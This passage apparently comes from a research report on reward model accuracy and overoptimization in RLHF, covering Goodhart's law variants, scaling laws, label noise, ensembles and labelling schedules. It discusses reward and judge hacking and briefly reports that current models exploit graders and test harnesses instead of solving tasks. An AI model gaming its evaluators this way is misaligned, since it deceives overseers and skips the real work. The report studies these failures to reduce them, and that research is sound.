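*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used AI judges directly, with no fitted reward model. The study trained two small models on school mathematics problems against judges that never saw the correct answers, in 12 pairings of model and judge. It measured each judge by its AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, which is a form of pairwise accuracy. Judges with higher AUC tended to end up accepting fewer of the wrong answers they had originally rejected (a rank correlation of −0.69). But the trained model's average accuracy on new problems did not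 rise by more than 4 points in any pairing. With correct answers as the reward, the larger model gained 5.4 points. So a more accurate judge limited judge hacking without making the policy noticeably better.

| Study | Compared | Optimization | Accuracy and policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 reward models | Best-of-16 | Correlation of 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 reward models | Reinforcement learning | Rough relation among weak reward models, flat above |
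| Frick and colleagues | 9 reward models | DPO | Correlation of 0.77 |
| Razin and colleagues | Reward models in the table above and two others | Reinforcement learning, one pass | Correlation of −0.28 (starting policy's answers) or −0.51 (public dataset) |
| Chen and colleagues | Reward models at many stages of training | Reinforcement learning, stopped early | Best at moderate accuracy |

The negative correlations in Razin and colleagues' row are partly due to the study's design, since the researchers deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model from which the policy learns slowly. When they averaged accuracy with reward variance, the correlation with the gain in gold reward rose to 0.94, higher than for either measure alone.

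### Optimization method or choice of reward models

The method of optimization explains a good part of the disagreement. Best-of-16 only chooses among the starting policy's answers and ignores the sizes of score differences, so accuracy measures nearly everything that affects its results. Frick and colleagues' use of DPO is also a mild test, because the reward model judged only the starting model's answers and had no part in the training that followed. In reinforcement learning, the reward model must score answers that change during training, and the sizes of its score differences determine how fast the policy changes. Malik and colleagues' results support this explanation best, because benchmark scores predicted best-of-*n* results even where they failed to predict reinforcement learning results.

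The choice of reward models also matters, because a correlation is easier to find among 113 reward models that range from poor to excellent than among nine of the best. Frick and colleagues chose their nine from the high scorers on the original RewardBench, an earlier public benchmark, and among them, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings of the trained models. The optimization method cannot account for the negative correlation, because DPO was the same for all nine. Malik and colleagues later found that outside developers' reward models performed less consistently across the old and new benchmarks than their own, and they suspect that developers had tuned models to the old one.

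A reward model can also suit one policy and not another. In Malik and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy descended from different fine-tuned models, even when the reward model was among the benchmark's top scorers. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and the best reward model depended on the language model being trained. A single accuracy figure can't capture these differences because it is the same for every policy the reward model might train.

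The reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves differed in size, starting model, training data and training time, but not in how carefully an overseer had judged the same pairs. The 0.87 correlation therefore does not show how much a policy gains when critiques or debates make the labels more accurate. Measuring that would require changing only the labels and then training the policy, while keeping the pairs, the reward model's starting network and the starting policy fixed.

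## Reward model overoptimization and its scaling laws

After fitting a reward model, a developer still has to decide how hard to optimize against it. *Overoptimization* begins when more optimization keeps raising the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. In the toy case it begins at best-of-4, and every larger *n* gives higher proxy scores and worse answers.

On a plateau, by contrast, gold reward stops rising but does not fall, so further training wastes money but does no harm. In *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*, Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) trained four open models with reinforcement learning and found that reward levelled off after about 80% of one pass through the data. But they tracked the training reward, and gold reward could still have been falling while that stayed flat.

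Overoptimization differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy also earns high scores on new prompts, because the reward model overrates the same kinds of answer there. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert therefore calls overoptimization a problem of measurement and not of generalization. The two problems are still connected, since a reward model that has overfitted its labels gives the policy errors to exploit. Lambert describes how Anthropic's researchers checked for this by splitting their preference data in half, fitting a 52-billion-parameter reward model to each half, training the policy against one and scoring it with both. A gap between the two scores reveals errors specific to one half of the labels, but the check can't detect a mistake that runs through all the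 labels, because both reward models would learn it.

Gold reward can also rise and then fall without a fitted reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the score came from written rubrics, gold reward on a medical test peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then declined while the proxy climbed to 72%.

Other curves are possible. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods that, like best-of-*n*, optimize without further training. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the same analysis also covers steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery, each under its own conditions. With best-of-*n*, a larger *n* selects answers nearer the top of the reward model's ranking, so the outcome depends on how gold reward varies along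 that ranking. If average gold reward rises all the way up, increasing *n* never lowers it. If it rises over most of the ranking but drops near the top, where the polished wrong answers are in the toy case, the policy can improve and then get worse. A reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount does no damage, because the ranking stays the same.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

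In the *regressional* form, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. The noise calculation by Gao and colleagues described above is another example, in which each extra point of proxy reward corresponds to only a fraction of a point of gold reward. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable because it affects every inexact measure.

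In the *extremal* form, optimization reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Suppose longer answers were always better in the data that overseers labelled. The reward model learns that longer is better without limit, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation, and describes the latter as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

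Length can also illustrate the *causal* form, in which the measure and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but a policy that pads its answers adds length without information. In this example, extra length never improved an answer, even among the labelled ones. A perfect overseer could expose the error only if the labelled pairs included padded answers next to concise ones.

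The *adversarial* form involves an agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which people collected by breeding cobras. The equivalent in training would be a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues did not expect their 2022 models to be capable of this, and warned that their results might stop applying once models were. Lambert reports that current models exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task. This may not be deliberate, but it makes the warning more relevant now than in 2022.

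### Rare but extreme errors

Even errors that are independent of the gold reward can be dangerous if extreme ones are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. Selecting for the measure still helps when the errors are normally distributed, but if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores.

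Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty doesn't prevent this kind of failure. Suppose a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and one answer in a billion scores 1,000 although it is no better than average. A policy that gives such answers once in every 1,000 replies, and otherwise stays the same, raises its average score by one point with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats from the original policy, while the gold reward stays the same. With normally distributed scores, the same gain would need at least half a nat. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, the average score can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero.

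They then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. When the larger one scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, the scores were roughly normal. They also searched for text that this reward model would score exceptionally highly, but the chat model would practically never write the best sequence they found. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would gain 0.026 in score and be 13.35 nats from the chat model. Current reward models therefore probably don't fail in this way.

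Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error has light tails and is independent of the gold reward, gold reward can rise without limit as the KL penalty weakens. But they doubt that real errors are independent, and the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed supports this doubt. The more likely cause of the fall is error that depends on the kind of answer, as in the extremal form.

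### Gold reward as a function of distance

Gao and colleagues gave a formula for the rise and fall. In the experiment described earlier, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against reward models of different sizes, all trained on error-free labels from a larger gold model.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With best-of-10, a 12-million-parameter reward model chose "A sponge". With best-of-100, it chose an answer about a tornado. It scored that answer much higher than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23), but the gold model scored it much lower (−0.34 against 0.48). With best-of-30,000, it chose a pothole, which both models scored above the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

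Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $R(d)$ the gain in gold reward. The formulas that fitted the averages are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between methods and between reward models. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast gold reward grows early on, and $b$ how quickly further optimization eats into the growth. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

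| Method | Distance at the peak | Gain at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | $a/2b$ | $a^2/4b$ | $a/b$ |
| Reinforcement learning | $e^{a/b-1}$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.2, best-of-*n* would peak at a distance of 2.5, with a gain of 1.25. That distance corresponds to a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about best-of-1,400. Halving $b$ would double the peak gain and quadruple the divergence at which it occurs.

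Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, and no theory predicted them. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training. They chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

They interpret the two constants with Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. Proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to $d$, and they attribute the gap between that slope and the smaller $a$ to regressional error, where part of each apparent gain is noise. They attribute $b$ mostly to the extremal form. They did not test this interpretation separately.

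Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. For best-of-*n*, $a$ and $b$ both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted every reward model and only $b$ changed, so a bigger reward model didn't make the policy improve faster at first, but the policy could be optimized further before it got worse.

Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one because it started out better, but the divergence at which gold reward peaked and the gap between proxy and gold reward were almost the same. A KL penalty had no measurable benefit beyond stopping early, since gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning used about ten times as much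 divergence as best-of-*n*. At equal proxy reward the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward.

More labels also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but $a$ and $b$ followed no clean pattern as the number of labels grew. The improvement depended on the number of different comparisons. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the reward model's loss on held-out labels at 0.684, barely below the 0.693 of random guessing, while a single pass over 8,000 reduced it to 0.655.

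The overseer in this experiment is never wrong, so the formulas describe the overoptimization that remains when the labels contain no errors. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. The experiment does not cover a second source of overoptimization, the difference between the labels and what people want.

### How many labels support how much optimization

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up the missing pattern for the number of labels. They ask how much gold reward a developer can gain with $M$ comparisons and a *divergence budget* $K$, the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows. Their answer is that the gain grows as

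$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Whichever is smaller, the budget or the logarithm of the number of labels, sets the limit.

The proof uses a simplified model. Each possible answer has an independent gold reward, normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. For each prompt, a random share $p$ of all answers is suitable. The starting policy is independent of the rewards, and the developer picks the pairs to compare without knowing them. In this model, the gain $\Delta$ has two upper limits.

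One limit comes from the divergence budget. Since the starting policy chooses blindly, the rewards of its answers are normally distributed around the average. A standard inequality relates averages under two policies to the divergence between them, and for any positive number $t$ it gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. When $K$ is half a nat, the bound is therefore one standard deviation, as in the example above.

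The other limit comes from the labels. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the policy has no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Of the labelled answers, at most $2pM$ on average suit a given prompt. Even a policy that knew their exact rewards could only pick the best of them, and the best of $m$ normally distributed rewards exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. Counting the option of an unlabelled answer as one more candidate gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Both limits apply, so

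$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

No method of fitting the reward model can beat this bound, because the proof lets the policy use the labels directly. The bound is the same for perfect and noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to it by comparing every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which takes about $M$ comparisons and ranks those answers completely. Choosing the top-ranked suitable answer then comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound when $K$ and $M$ are large.

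The theory explains where the gains in gold reward stop, but not why gold reward then falls. An ideal reward model would score each answer at its expected gold reward given the labels, and gold reward would level off under stronger optimization against it. Gold reward falls when a fitted reward model gives high scores to answers that the labels give little information about.

To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels. A 4-billion-parameter chat model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 pairs per prompt. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then had each reward model pick the best of *n* answers to each of 128 new prompts, for *n* up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any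 *n*.

For the smallest reward model with noise-free labels, four curves with two free constants each were fitted to the peaks from ten training sets.

| Peak gold reward grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit. The results rule out growth proportional to $M$ or its square root, but they barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ at this size, and a statistical test found no difference between the two. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest model very slightly better. With noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the two larger reward models better. The steeply diminishing returns are therefore well supported, but the exact curve is less certain. The fit is also weaker evidence for the theory's mechanism, because in the theory the policy chooses among labelled answers,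 whereas these reward models had to generalize to unseen prompts. The gold rewards were also not normally distributed in the four prompts the researchers examined.

### Setting the divergence budget

In practice, $K$ should grow with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the attainable gain unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Ten times as many labels justify a budget about 2.3 nats larger. In best-of-*n*, the divergence is close to $\log n - 1$, so *n* can grow in proportion to the number of labels.

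The rule gives the growth of the budget but not its starting value, because nobody knows the value for real prompts of $p$, which represents how far labels on one prompt help with another. A budget calibrated on best-of-*n* also does not carry over to reinforcement learning.

For scalable oversight, the formula suggests that buying fewer labels only slightly lowers the upper limit on the gain. At the prices used earlier, $250,000 buys about 373,000 unaided judgements or 50,000 judgements by an expert with a critique. Choosing the expert judgements lowers the limit by about 8% if every labelled answer is relevant to every prompt ($p = 1$), and by about 16% if only one in 1,000 is relevant. Removing a systematic error could easily be worth more than that, although the formula doesn't measure that benefit. The formula also can't justify going below the 2,000 or so comparisons that the reward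 models of Gao and colleagues needed.

Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. They used best-of-*n* and also reweighted the 8,192 sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and the fit was about as good. But reweighting can't produce an answer outside the sample, and its KL divergence can't exceed $\log 8192$, or about 9 nats. A policy in training can diverge much further and write answers that the starting policy would almost never produce, where extremal errors should be worst.

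The labels also came from a model, so the result doesn't cover mistakes that human overseers share. The researchers fixed all the comparisons in advance, adding prompts in a set order with 300 comparisons each. A developer who labels the current policy's answers during training chooses pairs based partly on earlier labels, which breaks an assumption of the proof. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences, policy training and adaptive collection to future work.

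## Whether better labels postpone overoptimization

Gao and colleagues fitted their formulas to reward models trained on error-free labels. Real overseers make mistakes, and a developer who pays for better oversight hopes that reducing those mistakes will improve gold reward. Gold reward might rise at the amount of optimization the developer already uses, it might peak later, so that the developer can optimize further before it starts to fall, or it might reach a higher peak. A change in the labels can produce some of these improvements without the others.

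### Moving the peak and raising it

For best-of-*n*, the gain in gold reward is $d(a - b\,d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. As an illustration, suppose a reward model has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, and better labels would either halve $b$ or raise $a$ to 1.2.

| Constants | Gain at $d=1$ | Gain at $d=2$ | Gain at $d=4$ | Peak at | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1$, $b=0.25$ | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | $d=2$ (4 nats) | 1.00 |
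| $a=1$, $b=0.125$ | 0.88 | 1.50 | 2.00 | $d=4$ (16 nats) | 2.00 |
| $a=1.2$, $b=0.25$ | 0.95 | 1.40 | 0.80 | $d=2.4$ (5.8 nats) | 1.44 |

Halving $b$ moves the peak to 16 nats, or about best-of-24-million, which is more answers than anyone would sample. At best-of-1,000, halving $b$ raises the gain from 0.95 to 1.69. Raising $a$ moves the peak much less, but it gives the better policy up to about best-of-34, after which halving $b$ does.

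Better labels could also raise both constants. With $a = 1.2$ and $b = 0.35$, the peak is slightly higher than before (1.03) but comes earlier, at $d = 1.7$, and by $d = 4$ the policy is worse than it was initially. Raychev and colleagues saw a similar pattern when a more accurate judge produced a higher peak but a worse final result.

The peak is more sensitive to $b$ in reinforcement learning than in best-of-*n*. If $a$ is four times $b$, cutting $b$ by a tenth moves the best-of-*n* peak 11% further out and raises it by 11%, but moves the reinforcement learning peak 56% further out and raises it by 40%. In both formulas, the gold reward eventually falls as long as $b$ is positive. Since $b$ was positive even with perfect labels, better labels can postpone the peak but probably can't remove it.

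### Flipped labels under growing pressure

Most experiments on this question deliberately degrade good labels. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback with language models, researchers flipped 0, 17.5, 25 or 35% of the labels, trained a reward model on each set and used it for best-of-*n* sampling. The lowest rate at which they saw overoptimization was 25%, and it grew roughly in step with the share of flipped labels. Label noise also accounted for most of the overoptimization they saw with their simulated annotators.

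*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) recreates the experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models and adds label noise. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote pairs of answers, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard and labelled them. The researchers then fitted reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters to the labels, either unchanged or with 25% flipped. Overoptimization under best-of-*n* was hard to see with correct labels, even at *n* = 12,500 (8.4 nats), but clear with 25% of the labels flipped.

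Both studies suggest that random errors make the peak come earlier and that removing them postpones it. But the labels don't fully determine where the peak is. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed. The one with the highest loss on held-out labels did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. An experimenter who trained only one reward model on each set of labels could easily mistake an effect of the seed for an effect of label quality.

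More recently, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. Adding 15% label noise lowered gold reward for every training method they compared. They published these results as curves without numerical values, so the size of the loss is uncertain. In another experiment, with 20,000 labels instead of 30,000, the reward model was less accurate and overoptimization set in earlier, both in standard training and with an ensemble of reward models. The prompts and the gold model also differed between the two experiments, so the earlier onset may not be due to accuracy alone.

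None of these studies reported values of $a$ and $b$ at different noise levels, which would show whether cleaner labels mostly help early on or mostly delay the decline. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simulation in which noisier comparisons led to greater losses from relying on the learned reward, but the simulation did not use a language model or test increasing optimization.

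### Why random errors leave the growth law alone

Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels when they measured how the peak gain grows with the number of comparisons $M$. They sampled each label with Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always preferring the better answer, which changed 33.6% of their 300,000 labels. The peak gain still grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, although the fit was slightly looser.

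Their theorem for noisy labels explains why. Comparing every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ answers nearly reaches the upper limit on the gain if the developer scores each answer by the share of its comparisons it wins. With 50,000 labels, that means 316 answers with 315 comparisons each. Any single label may be wrong, but the share of wins has a standard error of at most 0.03. Two answers are likely to swap places in the ranking only if they are almost equally good, so choosing the top-scoring answer loses little.

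As $M$ grows, each answer takes part in more comparisons and this loss shrinks to zero, while the gain keeps growing. Noise therefore doesn't change the *rate*, meaning how the gain depends on $M$ and the divergence budget $K$. It does change what the theorem can guarantee with a limited number of labels. The guaranteed gain is

$$c\,\sigma\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

where $\sigma$ and $p$ are as before and $c$ is a constant that depends on how large the noise is compared with $\sigma$, the spread of the gold rewards.

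The proof assumes that labelling errors are independent. Suppose all the overseers judge by the same mistaken standard, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the gold reward. As comparisons increase, the ranking of answers by share of wins converges to the overseers' ranking, not the true one. If both standards are normally distributed, choosing the best answer by the overseers' standard brings 0.8 times the gain of choosing by the gold reward, however many labels the developer buys. Under the $\sqrt{\log M}$ law, a developer with 50,000 labels would gain as much from correcting the standard as from increasing the number of labels to more than 20 million.

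Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the overseers' standard is as reliable for the most attractive answers as for ordinary ones. If overseers err mostly on answers that look excellent, gold reward can fall as the policy finds more such answers.

### Conservative use of uncertain scores

Without changing the labels, developers can also make the policy's training rely less on scores that might be wrong. They usually do this by training an *ensemble*, several reward models that differ only in some random choice, and giving less weight to the scores of answers on which the models disagree.

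Suppose five reward models score the two file-opening functions. All five give the secure function 0.5. Four give the insecure one 0.2, but the fifth overrates it at 2.0. The insecure function's average score is 0.56, so averaging picks it. Taking the lowest of the five scores gives it 0.2, and subtracting half the variance from the average gives it 0.30, so both conservative rules pick the secure function. If all five models give the insecure function 1.0, however, all three rules pick it.

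For best-of-*n*, Coste and colleagues found no overoptimization with either conservative rule, with or without flipped labels. Simple averaging overoptimized when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with flipped ones. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced performance. The benefits persisted with 35% of the labels flipped.

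Ensembles therefore partly substitute for clean labels when the errors are random. Label noise made the five models disagree more from the start, and the conservative rules can detect that disagreement. Ensembles are also fairly cheap. At the prices used earlier, fitting five reward models instead of one and running all five on 10 million answers adds $80,000, whereas replacing 50,000 unaided human judgements with expert ones adds $216,500. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists cheaper versions, such as giving one shared network several output layers or averaging the weights of several reward models.

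Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with human labels. They suspected that reward models built from the same pretrained model share too many errors, so they pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes. They then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, using human comparisons of summaries and of chatbot answers. The 25 reward models of one size were almost equally accurate on outputs like those in their training data, but two built from different pretrained models disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

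Ensembles helped, and those built from separately pretrained models helped more. In one best-of-*n* test on summaries, single reward models on average picked a better summary than the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. Ensembles of five reward models built from the same pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and ensembles of five built from separately pretrained models raised it to 90%. In reinforcement learning, gold reward fell most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. But pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, and according to Eisenstein and colleagues, the kinds of ensemble that need less compute all share one pretrained model.

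Some failures persisted with every ensemble. The share of chatbot answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the human-labelled data to roughly 50% after training. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models all gave these patterns higher scores, so an ensemble had no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization pushes the policy into regions far from the labelled data, where the models all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

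Better judgements on the same pairs would probably not have prevented the lists, because preferred and rejected answers contained lists equally often. The case of the summaries is less clear. People preferred slightly longer ones, which could have been reasonable among the summaries they saw, but the reward model extended that preference to lengths they never saw. Even an excellent overseer would need to judge some overlong summaries to correct the reward model.

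Dai and colleagues tried to keep the policy from writing answers unlike the labelled ones. They trained the reward model to predict the words of the labelled answers as well as to score them. During policy training, if the policy writes a word to which this model assigns a very low probability (below one in 10,000 in the main experiments), the method treats the continuation as worthless. In one run, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the policy's answer contained no such words, and on 58.1% when it contained at least one. Two more runs gave similar gaps.

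They also compared methods using labels from a public preference dataset, with GPT-4o in place of human judges. The table gives Elo ratings at two points in training.

| Training method | Start | Step 79 | Step 158 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 1178 | 1182 | 1164 |
| Lowest score from an ensemble | 1178 | 1202 | 1195 |
| Penalty for unfamiliar words | 1178 | 1225 | 1254 |

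The differences are modest (the best policy beat the starting one 62% of the time), but only the policy trained with the penalty was still improving at the end. Dai and colleagues note that their method assumes a reward model that has learned people's preferences well. If overseers prefer insecure functions among the familiar answers, the policy will learn to write insecure functions using familiar words. Conservative methods mainly reduce shift error, so once a developer uses them, label error makes up a larger share of the remaining error. Better oversight is therefore a complement to conservative methods as well as an alternative.

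### Systematic errors and the peak

The experiments above that worsened the labels all added independent random errors, whereas scalable oversight is mainly meant to remove recurring errors. The toy case illustrates how the effect could differ. Its reward model overrates polished wrong answers, which make up 2% of the starting policy's output. If a critique exposes the flaws in some kinds of polished wrong answer, and the reward model learns from the corrected labels to score those kinds below correct answers, the remaining kinds still get the highest scores.

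| Polished wrong answers still overrated | Best *n* | Correct at best *n* | Correct at best-of-100 | Correct at best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 90% | 13% | 0% |
| Half | 5 | 94% | 37% | 0% |
| One in ten | 7 | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| None | No peak | – | 100% | 100% |

Removing nine tenths of the mistakes moves the peak only from best-of-4 to best-of-7, but it cuts the policy's error rate at the peak from about 10% to under 2%. The peak hardly moves because one remaining kind of overrated answer is enough to mislead the reward model, and a larger sample soon contains one. With errors like these, better oversight improves the policy at the same optimization pressure and raises the peak, but does little to postpone it. If a developer halved the mistakes and therefore went from best-of-4 to best-of-100, the policy's accuracy would fall from 90% to 37%.

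This differs from the formula, in which halving $b$ doubles both the height and the distance of the peak. The formula may not hold when the labels contain systematic errors.

### An experiment with assisted labels

These studies each cover part of the path from assisted oversight to an optimized policy. Saunders et al. and Elasky et al. studied assisted judgements but did not train a reward model or policy on them. Kenton et al. trained a policy on debate without a learned reward model. Lee et al. came closest, but they improved the labels with a better prompt and tested only one amount of optimization. None of these studies trained a reward model on debate-assisted or critique-assisted labels and then measured gold reward as optimization pressure increased, though others may have.

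Such an experiment could use programming problems with hidden tests, so that the gold standard doesn't share the reward model's blind spots. Eisenstein and colleagues have shown why this matters. A judge that had not trained on their preference data found more reward hacking than an evaluator that had. The policy would write pairs of programs, and the same pairs would receive four sets of labels:

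- labels from an overseer without help
- labels from the same overseer after reading a critique or debate
- the unaided labels, with randomly chosen mistakes corrected until they are as accurate as the assisted ones
- correct labels, from the hidden tests

The researchers would fit reward models to each set, starting from the same network and using at least five random seeds, because results varied so much between seeds in Coste and colleagues' work. They would then measure gold reward at many values of *n* and at many points during reinforcement learning.

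The best-of-*n* part is affordable. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The answers don't depend on the labels, so researchers could generate them once and rescore them with each new reward model. They also wouldn't need new samples for each *n*, because they could sort each prompt's answers by score and calculate how often each would score highest in a random group of *n*. At $5 per judgement, 10,000 assisted labels would cost $50,000, and AI overseers would cost much less.

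If the assisted labels and the randomly corrected ones produced the same curve, label accuracy would be enough to predict the labels' value. If the assisted labels produced a higher curve, it would matter which mistakes the critique or debate removed. If even the correct labels produced the same curve as the unaided ones, the strong claim that the reward model cancels the gains from better oversight would hold, at least for that task.

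## Labelling before training and during training

In the experiments of the previous section, researchers collected all labels before optimization, but developers can also collect them while the policy is changing. In *offline labelling*, developers collect every label before policy training, on an earlier model's outputs. In *fully online labelling*, they collect labels on the current policy's outputs throughout training and refit the reward model as labels arrive. In *batched labelling*, which falls between the two, they collect labels on one batch of outputs, fit a reward model and train the policy against it, then repeat with a new batch from the trained policy.

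| Schedule | Outputs that overseers judge | Reward model during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | An earlier model's | Fixed |
| Batched | The latest policy's, once per round | Fixed within a round, refitted between rounds |
| Fully online | The current policy's, throughout | Refitted repeatedly |

The literature uses "offline" and "online" inconsistently. Stiennon and colleagues called their procedure offline, although they alternated between labelling large batches and retraining. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) called theirs online in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although they trained a new policy roughly every week rather than updating one continuously. Both count as batched labelling in this report.

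### Fresh samples and fresh labels

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers at every step, whether developers collect the labels before or during training. Many papers therefore call reinforcement learning "online" even when all the labels were collected before training. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses the word this way when comparing reinforcement learning with methods such as DPO, which usually learn only from a fixed set of labelled answers. It proves that the DPO family is certain to reach the best policy only if the labelled data cover the possible answers very broadly, whereas reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. New answers from the policy can therefore help even without new labels.

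Sampling fresh responses during training adds no new information about what overseers want, so a fixed reward model's mistakes remain. In *LIONs* (2024), one round of DPO on 10,000 fresh pairs matched offline DPO on 100,000 pairs on chat benchmarks. A reward model appears to have labelled the fresh pairs, so the result supports fresh sampling but doesn't show what new judgements from overseers would add.

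### How fresh labels reduce shift error

Suppose the reward model overrates file-opening functions that have long explanatory comments, and overseers have never compared any such functions. With offline labels, nothing corrects the high scores, so the policy writes more and more of these functions. With online labels, the functions soon appear among the pairs that overseers compare, because the policy now writes many of them. If the overseers pick the secure function whether or not it has comments, the refitted reward model scores comments lower and the policy is no longer rewarded for adding them.

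Labels collected during training are concentrated on the outputs the policy is producing, which matter most to its training. But they correct errors late, because the policy must start exploiting an error before anyone can label the results. The correction also depends on the overseers, because new labels reduce shift error but not label error. An overseer who prefers polished wrong answers, like those in the toy case, would confirm the reward model's mistake in every round.

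### Games and simulated robots

The early evidence for online labelling came from agents that learned to play games and control simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare one- to two-second video clips of an agent's behaviour while the agent trained on a reward model fitted to the comparisons. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The researchers took the first clips from an untrained policy and collected labels less often as training went on.

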